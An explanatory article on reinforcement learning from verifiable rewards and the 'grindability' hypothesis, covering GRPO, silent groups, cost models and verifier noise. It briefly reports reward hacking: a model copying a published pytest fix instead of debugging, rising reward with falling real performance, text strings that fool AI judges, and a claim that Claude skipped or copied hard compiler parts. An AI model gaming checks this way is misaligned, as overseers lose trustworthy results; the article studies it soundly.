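# Grindability: whether cheap, checkable practice predicts which AI capabilities improve fastest

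## How models learn from automatically checked attempts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. They first learn to predict text. They then practise through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts a task many times, a computer program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. RLVR suits some skills far better than others. A computer can check the answer to an algebra problem in a fraction of a second and pose the problem again a thousand times, whereas an experiment on living cells may take a week and use up its materials. The grindability hypothesis is that the amount of scored practice a budget can buy predicts which AI abilities improve fastest.

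### Pretraining

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pretraining, a program takes a real document, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books.

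Pretraining only trains a model to match its text, so the model learns common mistakes as readily as correct solutions. Still, the resulting model can produce plausible attempts at almost anything. According to DeepSeek, the mathematics and code in its pretraining text supplied the candidate solutions that later training selects from.

### One step of practice

RLVR starts with a pretrained model and a set of tasks that a computer can check. One task might be a competition problem whose answer is 12. The trainer gives the model this problem sixteen times, and the solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Each complete attempt, from the start of the task to the scored result, is a *rollout*. A *verifier* scores every rollout, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the better rollouts more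 probable and those in the worse ones less probable, and the slightly altered model moves on to the next tasks. The task, the available tools and the scoring rule together make up the *environment*.

The verifier can be crude. For mathematics, DeepSeek used a rule that compared the model's final answer with an answer key, and for programming it used test cases that the submitted code had to pass. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Preparing problems for an answer key also takes some work. *DAPO* (2025), an open account of such a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes rewriting problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

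How strongly should each attempt count? A widely used answer comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method before it trained a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt would score. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the second model and compared each attempt with the others at the same question. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

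$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training program scales its adjustment for each attempt by these numbers, so the upward push on each right attempt is three times as strong as the downward push on each wrong one. With four right out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, and with one right, they are +2.65 and −0.38.

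So the rarer a success is, the more weight it gets. This helps when the success reflects a good idea, but it does harm when the success was luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) criticizes GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, the *DeepSeekMath* method) for giving a right answer reached by chance the same outsized weight as one reached by sound reasoning. Lucky answers are a practical concern because DeepSeek's training questions included 22,000 multiple-choice ones in science with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right between one time in eight and one time in four.

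### Why it takes so many attempts

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They show that for right-or-wrong scores, the strength of the update is exactly the group's standard deviation, which is largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong.

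The chance of a silent group follows from elementary probability. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, independently each time, then all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group is what remains:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 16 | Useful groups, G = 64 |
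|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of sixteen give the model anything to learn from, so the trainer needs roughly 108 attempts per useful group. At 0.1%, that number rises to about 1,000. Larger groups are useful more often but require more attempts, so at these low success rates the number of attempts per useful group rises only slightly with group size.

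Silent groups are common in real training data too. Bay and Yearick calculated how many groups would be silent using records of 64 attempts by a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at each of 215,608 mathematics problems. The share was 44% with eight attempts per group, 32% with sixteen and 17% with 64. They estimated that 11.2% of the problems would produce silent groups at any group size, because the model had solved them either never or every time. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, since a problem with no success in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of one in a few hundred.

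One remedy is to keep sampling until the batch holds only mixed groups, discarding the rest. In *DAPO*'s experiments, this raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any change in the series. It was added last, on top of the other changes, so its separate contribution is uncertain. The discarded attempts still cost money, and discarding groups cannot produce a success when every attempt fails. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports an extreme case with long visual Sudoku puzzles. On the hardest set, 99.7% of groups had no variation in score because every attempt was wrong. Larger groups did not help, but training the model on two easier sets of puzzles first reduced the share of groups without variation to 54.7%.

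Tasks therefore have to be ones the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As training goes on, the model reliably solves more and more of them, and the trainer has to replace those with harder ones. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training, but had to select questions that were as hard as possible while still within the model's reach.

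DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run cost $202,000, not counting pretraining, or a little under four cents per attempt. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

### Credit assignment, reset and reward hacking

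An attempt consists of thousands of small choices but receives a score only at the end. Working out which choices caused the success or failure is called *credit assignment*. If a model misreads a geometry problem, notices, starts again and gets the right answer, the basic method gives every token of that attempt the same positive advantage, so training reinforces the misreading along with the correction. Training corrects for this only over many attempts, because misreadings appear more often in failures than in successes.

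This gets harder as attempts grow longer. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, and many researchers expected mathematics and code to need that. One score at the end turned out to be enough, as Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* recounts. The same article expresses doubt that this approach, used on attempts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, will work on tasks of a million tokens or more, where feedback comes only after hours or days. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, supports that doubt, reporting that the training of agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) tends to stall or collapse where scores are sparse and hard to verify. But the range has already widened to attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese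 company Xiaomi. Most of the training signal for these models is still a single number applied across the whole attempt, with extra penalties for identifiable mistakes such as malformed tool commands.

Comparing attempts within a group also assumes that they all started from the same state. Returning the environment to exactly that state is called a *reset*. Resetting a mathematics problem only requires asking the question again, but resetting a software repair requires restoring the original files. If the second attempt started with files that the first had already fixed, its score would not measure its own work. Xiaomi runs each office-work task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the trainer can restore to a fixed state. It also replaces outside services with local imitations, so that a slow network or a usage limit cannot change the result.

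*Reward hacking* means scoring well with the verifier without doing what the task was meant to require. In one of Xiaomi's cases, the task was to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a widely used program for testing software. The model installed a newer release and read its source code to find the published fix. A copied fix can pass every test, and training then reinforces the copying just as it would have reinforced actual debugging.

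Xiaomi removed leftover files that revealed solutions, cut off network access and had another AI agent search for remaining leaks until it found none. During training, a grading model examined attempts and set the reward for confirmed cheats to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, though that figure excludes any cheats the grader missed. DeepSeek had the same problem when it used a learned model to score helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell.

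### From board games to the models of 2026

Reinforcement learning is older than language models. It was used to train programs that mastered chess and Go, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero in 2017. Board games are nearly ideal for this method because the rules are exact, a new game starts instantly, and nobody disputes who won. Applying it to systems that work in ordinary language was harder.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. According to Patel and AJ, o1 came from applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o, and gained most in fields with checkable answers. OpenAI did not publish the details. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and described how it was trained. DeepSeek had also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions to imitate. R1-Zero's answers grew longer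 during training, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The result was hard to reproduce. The *DAPO* team's first run scored 30 on AIME, against 47 for DeepSeek's version of the same base model, and the team had to make several changes to the training method to reach 50.

By 2026 this training had become a standard and expensive part of building a model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes laboratories using it to improve models in chosen fields, with software tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics and task completion for agents. Xiaomi pretrained its larger model on 30 trillion tokens, then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning. Each step used about 25,000 attempts, 16 for each of 1,568 tasks. Generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model 43.5% and grading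 12.7%. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, the model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run.

The mix of tasks has also changed. In January 2025, DeepSeek said it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. In Xiaomi's 2026 run, coding made up 68% of the training tasks.

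## What grindability means and how it differs from verifiability

The checks that held DeepSeek back in software engineering were slow, but they were automatic. Whether a computer can judge an attempt is therefore a separate question from how many judged attempts a developer can get, although two influential statements from 2025 used "verifiability" to cover both.

### Three statements of the idea

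The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, began with the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. From this Wei drew a "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is loose, since neither quantity has a unit, but Wei lists five conditions:

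- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- A checker can judge any solution in a few seconds.
- It can judge many solutions at the same time.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by degree, beyond pass or fail.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The conditions concern a finished solution and don't cover how long it took to produce or whether the next attempt can start from the same place. Wei does bring in volume when explaining the law, crediting fast iteration for digital progress being ahead of physical progress. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record consists almost entirely of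 checkable tasks and cannot show that AI does worse on uncheckable ones.

Four months later, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the word more broadly in *Verifiability* (2025). He calls a task verifiable to the extent that an AI system can practise it. The environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the system can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Only the last condition is about judging. On tasks without these properties, AI systems have to improve through generalization from other training, or through weaker methods such as imitation.

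Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (not the Patel of Patel and AJ), distinguished grindability from verifiability in June 2026. In *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, a conversation with the creator of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel asked why AI had been so slow to learn computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and programs. Success there is easy to check, for example by seeing whether a parcel is on its way. "It's not just verifiability; it has to be grindable," Patel concluded. A developer cannot send a thousand copies of a model through the same Amazon checkout, because the shop will detect and block the bots, and building a copy of every website takes a great deal of labour. Starting a business or trading for a day raises a similar problem, because the world has changed by the second attempt. Patel called this a "totally naive theory" from someone outside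 the AI companies, so it is best read as an informed guess.

Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published a few days earlier, gives a fuller definition, in which a domain is grindable if a developer can run many parallel rollouts against a deterministic, replayable simulator. It adds court cases and elections to the examples. It also attributes the requirement to current models needing vastly more training examples than people do. A system that could learn a trade from a few dozen tries would depend much less on that trade being grindable.

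| Property | Wei | Karpathy | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what counts as good | Required | Implied | Part of verifiability |
| Automatic scoring | Implied | Required | Part of verifiability |
| Fast checks, many at once | Required | Implied by "efficient" | Implied by parallel attempts |
| Score closely tracks quality | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
| Credit for partial success | Required | Not stated | Not stated |
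| A new attempt can start | Not stated | Required | Required, from an identical copy |
| Many attempts are affordable | Not stated | Required | Required, in parallel |
| Same action, same result | Not stated | Not stated | Required |

So Karpathy's definition already included most of grindability. Patel gave it a separate name and added a case that checkability alone could not explain.

The training method doesn't require strict determinism. Backgammon depends on dice rolls, yet in the early 1990s a program called TD-Gammon learned to play nearly as well as the best humans by playing against itself. Chance adds noise, but it averages out over more games. An environment that changes over time is a bigger problem, because earlier attempts may no longer be relevant to the current task.

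### Counting usable attempts

A simple model makes the term more exact. Suppose a developer has a budget B to spend over a period T. Each attempt costs c, which includes running the model, the environment and the check. It takes time t, which includes the reset, and the developer can run k attempts side by side. The number of usable attempts is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{B}{c},\ \frac{kT}{t}\right)$$

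The first term is the number of attempts the money can buy. The second is the number that fit into the time, because each of the k slots can run T/t attempts one after another. The smaller term sets the limit. The figures in the two cases below are illustrative, except for the four cents per attempt, which is roughly the cost in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run.

| | Maths problem | Checkout on a live shop website |
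|---|---|---|
| Budget B | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Period T | 30 days | 30 days |
| Cost per attempt c | $0.04 | $0.50 |
| Parallel slots k | 10,000 | 5 |
| Time per attempt t | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Attempts the money buys, B/c | 5,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Attempts the time allows, kT/t | 216,000,000 | 14,400 |
| Usable attempts N | 5,000,000 | 14,400 |

The five slots represent the number of accounts a shop might tolerate before blocking them, and the fifteen minutes include cancelling the order and emptying the basket. The maths problem gets about 350 times as many attempts as the checkout, or 312,500 groups of sixteen against 900. Doubling the budget would double the maths attempts but add no checkout attempts, because the checkout uses only $7,200 of its $200,000.

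A private copy of the shop would remove that limit. If the copy cost $100,000 to build and ran 2,000 sessions at once, the remaining money would buy 200,000 attempts, nearly fourteen times as many as before.

Time can limit practice even when everything happens inside a computer. *RLVP* (2026) describes theorem-proving experiments in which the graphics chips running the model sat nearly idle while a proof checker on ordinary processors verified each step. Adding only more graphics chips would not have helped. The paper recommends running many checkers for each graphics chip, which raises k.

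N does not measure the variety of tasks. To avoid silent groups, the developer also needs a supply of new tasks at a suitable difficulty, and some domains may allow many attempts but have few tasks.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far the model assumes that every score is correct. Suppose instead that the verifier flips a right-or-wrong score at random with probability e. A correct attempt then scores 1 with probability 1 − e, and a wrong one scores 1 with probability e. The average gap between correct and wrong attempts shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. Since the random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of attempts, getting an equally clear signal takes about

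$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many attempts. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. At 50% the score is a coin toss and no number of attempts is enough. With a 30% error rate, the 14,400 checkout attempts are worth about 2,300 clean ones.

This approximation works well when the model succeeds about half the time, but it greatly underestimates the penalty for hard tasks. If a model solves 1% of its problems and the verifier errs 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 attempts, on average 9 correct answers and 99 wrong ones score 1, so eleven out of every twelve rewards go to wrong answers. With the extra scatter in the scores included, the same reasoning gives a penalty of about 15 instead of 1.6.

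*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general measure, J, which is the share of correct attempts the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. If both types of error occur at the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e. When J is above zero, noise mostly slows learning. When J is at or below zero, extra computing power does not help, and training may make the model worse. For the same J, the paper finds that accepting wrong attempts often does more damage than rejecting correct ones, which fits the arithmetic for hard tasks. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) assumes that J is positive, estimates the two error rates from a small calibration set, and adjusts the training to compensate.

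Some of the noise comes from disagreement among human judges. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no verifier with a fixed verdict for each answer can be perfectly accurate on tasks where human judges disagree, and that rewards based on human preferences become noisier as the disagreement grows. Wei's first condition, agreement on what is good, can therefore be measured on the same scale as the other errors. If three in ten readers would disagree with the majority's verdict on an essay, and one randomly chosen reader scores each attempt, then e is 0.3 and the developer needs about six times as many attempts.

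### Cases where the two notions come apart

In *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, Rodriguez (2026) replied to Patel that verifiability is one of several dimensions, and that mathematics, code and board games score high on all of them. If so, we can't tell from success in these fields which dimension mattered. Tasks that score high on one dimension and low on another are more informative.

Trading and building new businesses are both verifiable but hardly grindable. A day of trading produces a profit or loss that is exact to the cent, but there are only about 250 trading days a year. A developer could run a thousand small accounts on the same day, but they would all face the same news, so comparing them would show which trades suited that day and much less about trading in general. New businesses are even harder to grind. An auditor can check a company's profits, but a fund that backed 100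 AI-run ventures for three years would have only 100 attempts to learn from, each in a different market.

Essay writing has the opposite problem. A model can write thousands of essays on the same question in parallel, and another model can grade them immediately, so N is very large. But the grades may be poor. In the June conversation, Sanderson suspected that models can tell a B essay from an A essay, but not an A essay from one that people would want to read. Patel added that models mistake bad essays for good ones when they have all the features a good essay is supposed to have.

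A model can learn to trigger errors like these, so they do not average out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, describes experiments on strings of text that make an AI judge accept wrong answers. Extra training on the known strings cut the judge's false acceptances during a training run from an average of 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Statistical corrections may not solve this problem. One failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when it had the true error rates, and researchers had not tested it on errors that a model can exploit. Each additional attempt gives the model another chance to find a weakness in the judge, so past some point a larger N can make the trained model worse.

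*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a related trade-off. When the source of judgement is closer to the model under evaluation, scores are more frequent and take fewer resources to produce, but it is harder to show that they reflect real performance. Developers can therefore gain grindability by giving up some verifiability.

Checking can also be harder than the task itself. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Patel's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. He estimated that it took perhaps a hundred years to see how productive the idea was. A slow check adds to c and t in the formula, so such a task scores badly on both grindability and verifiability.

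For training, the amount of work needed to check an answer matters more than how that amount compares with the work of solving the problem. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, but a computer can do either almost instantly, so a model could practise such sums millions of times.

How easy a task is to check also depends on what the developer has prepared. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that a competition problem is easy to check only for someone who has the answer. Without it, checking is almost as hard as solving. A model working on a new problem has no answer key, so it has to judge its own work or rely on another model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check solutions and found that checking helped more on Sudoku than on matrix multiplication. The paper sees no way to check a matrix product without redoing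 the work, but computers can do so with a randomized test known since the 1970s. How verifiable a task is can therefore depend on which checking methods people have thought of.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a predictable order of AI progress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scored practice drives current gains. Other things being equal, a model improves more at a task if it gets more usable attempts.
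2. The gains stay close to what the model practised.
3. Domains differ greatly in grindability, and the differences last for years.
4. Therefore AI capabilities arrive in a predictable order, with the most grindable first.

The first premise is hard to separate from how much companies choose to spend. *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* gives grading at scale as the main reason developers train so heavily on mathematics and code, but it also lists the money to be made from coding, the companies' own expertise in it, and the prestige of doing well at subjects people find hard. In the formula, these other reasons raise B, while grindability concerns c, k and t, so code could be ahead partly because its budget is larger.

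According to Patel's essay, AI companies are betting against the second premise. They expect practice on millions of checkable tasks to produce a general problem-solver, and Patel calls it an open question whether this will work. He doubts it partly because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remarked that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to handle long ones. That is thin evidence about transfer between subjects, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Karpathy also leans toward doubt. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his April 2026 talk, reports him saying that users "fly" on skills that were part of the reinforcement learning and struggle on those outside the training data. If practice in mathematics instead improved everything about equally, grindability would be of little use for predicting which capabilities improve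 fastest.

The third premise depends on c, k and t staying fixed, and people are working to change them. Patel himself expects computer use to improve a great deal once coding models can build faithful copies of websites. His more recent forecast, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), challenges the premise more. He argues that AI research resembles the well-scoped mathematics at which models excel, and that automating it will produce systems as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. On that timetable, domains would still improve in the predicted order, but the gaps between them might be too short to matter much.

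Researchers disagree about whether AI research is checkable enough for this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses Cindy Wu's criticism that improving a score first requires defining a good one, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answers that many suitable measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that no other difference between domains outweighs grindability. For computer use, Patel lists two rival explanations: pretraining includes much less good visual material, and video fills up a model's context (the material it can process at once) far faster than text does. A 350-fold gap in attempts may well outweigh such differences, but a twofold gap probably would not, so the hypothesis is most useful for comparing domains that differ greatly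 in grindability.

### Level and rate of improvement

"AI is best at grindable tasks" is a prediction about the level of ability on a given date, while "AI is improving fastest at grindable tasks" is a prediction about the rate of change. Patel compares levels when he observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot be his video editor. The premises mainly support a claim about rates, since practice produces improvement. The level also depends on pretraining, so a model may summarize articles well without much practice at it.

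When a capability arrives depends on both its starting level and its rate of improvement. If an ability starts at level L and rises by a steady r points a year, it reaches a required level H after (H − L)/r years. Suppose skill A scores 80 and gains 4 points a year, while skill B scores 20 and gains 25. If useful work requires a score of 90, A gets there first, after 2.5 years against 2.8, but if it requires 95, B does, after 3 years against 3.75. The order can therefore change with the score a job requires, even if both rates are known exactly.

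Rates of improvement are also hard to compare. A model that scores 97% on a test can gain at most three more points, however fast its ability is growing, and ten points on one test may be a much bigger step than ten on another. One common scale is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, but even this requires tasks with a clear result. As Patel notes, skills that people cannot make benchmarks for are also hard to train with current methods. Data on progress are therefore scarcest for the least grindable skills.

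Comparing the same domain before and after practice becomes easier avoids some of these problems. When a developer builds a good copy of a shop website, models can make many more practice attempts, while the task and its commercial value stay the same. If the hypothesis is right, models should then start improving faster at completing checkouts on the real site.

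## Whether cheap practice explains the gains, and how far they spread

Practice clearly improves models. The gains of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME and of Xiaomi's larger model on DeepSWE each happened during reinforcement learning on a single pretrained model, so little else can explain them. It is less clear that practice is the reason checkable skills are ahead of other skills, or that its benefits are limited to tasks similar to those a model practised.

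### What one score can teach

Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that models learn very little from this kind of practice relative to the computing power it uses. During pretraining, a model receives the correct next token at every step. Identifying one token among 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of its text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 new bits.

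In RLVR, a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information per attempt. Ord assumes attempts were roughly 10,000 tokens long around the time of o1, so the score provided at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million tokens, or at most 0.000001 bits per token. That is about three million times less than in late pretraining.

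Even one bit is the best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, its score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%, so the success rates that produce many silent groups also produce uninformative scores.

By this argument, R1-Zero's 5.3 million right-or-wrong scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining offered about 5.5 terabytes, some eight million times as much. Training on the scores still raised the model's accuracy on AIME fivefold. The model probably learned from them when to use methods it had already picked up in pretraining, rather than much new mathematics.

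Ord warns against reading too much into such figures. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than pretraining offers. Scores for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution worked nearly always helps, but knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely does.

### More practice or longer thinking

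Practice also changes how long a model thinks before it answers, and longer answers cost more money every time someone uses the model. Ord has tried to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer thinking, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart that added data from o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord concludes that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from much longer chains of reasoning, about thirty times longer in one example. Training added less at a fixed length, but it also made the extra length useful.

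The o3 chart implies about 15.5 points for each tenfold increase in training. As a rough rule, then, a domain with R times as much practice gains an extra

$$15.5 \times \log_{10} R$$

points. The 350-fold gap between the maths problem and the shop checkout would be worth about 39 points, and a twofold gap fewer than five. This supports using grindability only for domains that are far apart. The rule comes from the middle range of a single test, however, and it measures computing power, which also rises when attempts get longer.

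Developers may find further increases in reinforcement learning much harder to afford. In Ord's example, raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. Once it equals the pretraining budget, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI presented with its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord wrote in October 2025 that one more tenfold increase would probably end the period of cheap growth. That would slow improvement most in the most grindable skills, because money, rather than time or access, limits their practice.

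The slope may not be fixed, though. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) found that scores flatten out towards a ceiling whose height depends on the training recipe. Better recipes could therefore give developers more improvement for the same number of attempts.

Progress also did not slow in the months after Ord's forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering) that several new models had exceeded his expectations and that he expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. This only partly contradicts Ord, since Greenblatt expected most of the extra computing power to go into pretraining. He also attributed some of the rapid progress in 2025 to easy gains from reinforcement learning and to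 spending more on each task.

### Checking while working

Greenblatt's main argument is that cheap checking helps twice. A developer can use it to train the model, and the model can use it again on the job. Given a well-specified program to write, a model can first write a set of tests, then run them, fix what fails and repeat, for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision along the way usually does little harm, because a failing test exposes it. Greenblatt distinguishes three kinds of task:

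- tasks that the model can easily check for itself while working
- tasks that a developer can score for training, but that the model cannot easily check
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check

Greenblatt judges that performance drops much more when the model can't check its own work than it drops further when the developer can't score that work either. That is a problem for the grindability hypothesis, which is about scoring during training. If he is right, practice explains only a modest part of the lead that easily checked software has over everything else. But the benefits of practice and self-checking are hard to separate, because a model may use tests well during a task only because it practised with them in training.

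A simple model shows why self-checking could matter so much. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at an average rate of λ per hour of work, measured in the time a skilled person would need, and catches and repairs a share s of them. The length of task it completes half the time is then

$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda(1-s)}$$

If a model makes one mistake every ten hours and repairs none of them, its time horizon is about 7 hours. If it catches and fixes 95% of its mistakes, the horizon is about 139 hours, twenty times as long. Raising the catch rate to 97.5% doubles the horizon, and raising it to 98.75% doubles it again. Each doubling takes a smaller improvement than the one before, which is close to Greenblatt's explanation of why the growth of time horizons on easily checked tasks seems to be accelerating.

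Greenblatt estimates that the actual gap is also about twentyfold between the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and need no new ideas, and the horizon on the test suite of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. He had earlier expected a factor of four, and now finds a gap of well over a hundred plausible. On tasks chosen at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thinks horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

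These estimates are rough. METR (2026) put the time horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Greenblatt based his figure for easily checked tasks on demonstrations and his own trials, without a comparable test suite. He also thinks the tasks a model completes nine times in ten are much shorter.

In his trials, Greenblatt had models work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. With only an hour or two of written guidance from him, they produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or beat a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative, and the code quality was low. On a harder AI research problem, where results were also easy to check, models in a similar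 set-up made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They kept making small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas. The research problem was already well optimized, which made progress harder, but the contrast suggests that easy checking helps much less when the work needs new ideas.

Other results fit Greenblatt's account. The research group Epoch AI built a test called MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and a set of test cases. The model can run the original program but cannot see its code. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 22*, Claude Opus 4 completed a task that needed 650 lines of code, Opus 4.5 one that needed 1,200, and Opus 4.6 one that needed 7,700. Epoch estimated that the 7,700-line task would take a person several weeks.

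One of Greenblatt's examples is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, which Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. A reader objected in the comments that Claude had skipped or copied the hard parts and that the compiler ran more than 100,000 times slower than an ordinary one. If the tests checked only for correct output, they did little to make the model improve anything else.

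### Work that divides easily

Another commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered a different explanation, that these projects are easy to split up. An unlimited supply of programmers who each worked for a few days and then left could still recreate an existing program. Each would pick a failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run the tests to make sure nothing else broke. The search for security flaws can be split up in a similar way, since different people can look in different places. On this view, a project that takes one person a year may require only the ability to do a few days of connected work, many times over.

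The commenter thought this was the main reason models succeeded on the longest tasks, and that they would do worse where a large team of newcomers would struggle. Such a team would write code that is hard to maintain and make many mistakes in whatever the tests did not cover, which is roughly how the AI projects turned out.

Greenblatt broadly agreed. He thought it fairly likely that the models' horizon was only a few days when measured this way, and said his own software worked mostly by splitting tasks up. But he said a model with a horizon of about a week on this measure could still speed up AI research a great deal, even if total labour were capped at about 100 times what a task normally takes.

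Checking work and dividing it into parts are closely linked, because tests let a newcomer change one part safely. But when the parts of a program depend heavily on each other, the tests can be clear even though improving one part at a time doesn't make the program better. Greenblatt mentions as examples programs that run across many computers at once and programs built around difficult algorithms.

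### Money and measurement

Coding may also improve quickly because it is profitable and so attracts larger training budgets, even if checkable tasks are no easier to learn. Ord observes that the impressive results of reinforcement learning are in exactly the subjects that companies chose for extra training. The effects of spending and checkability are hard to separate, because cheap scoring is itself a reason to spend money on a subject.

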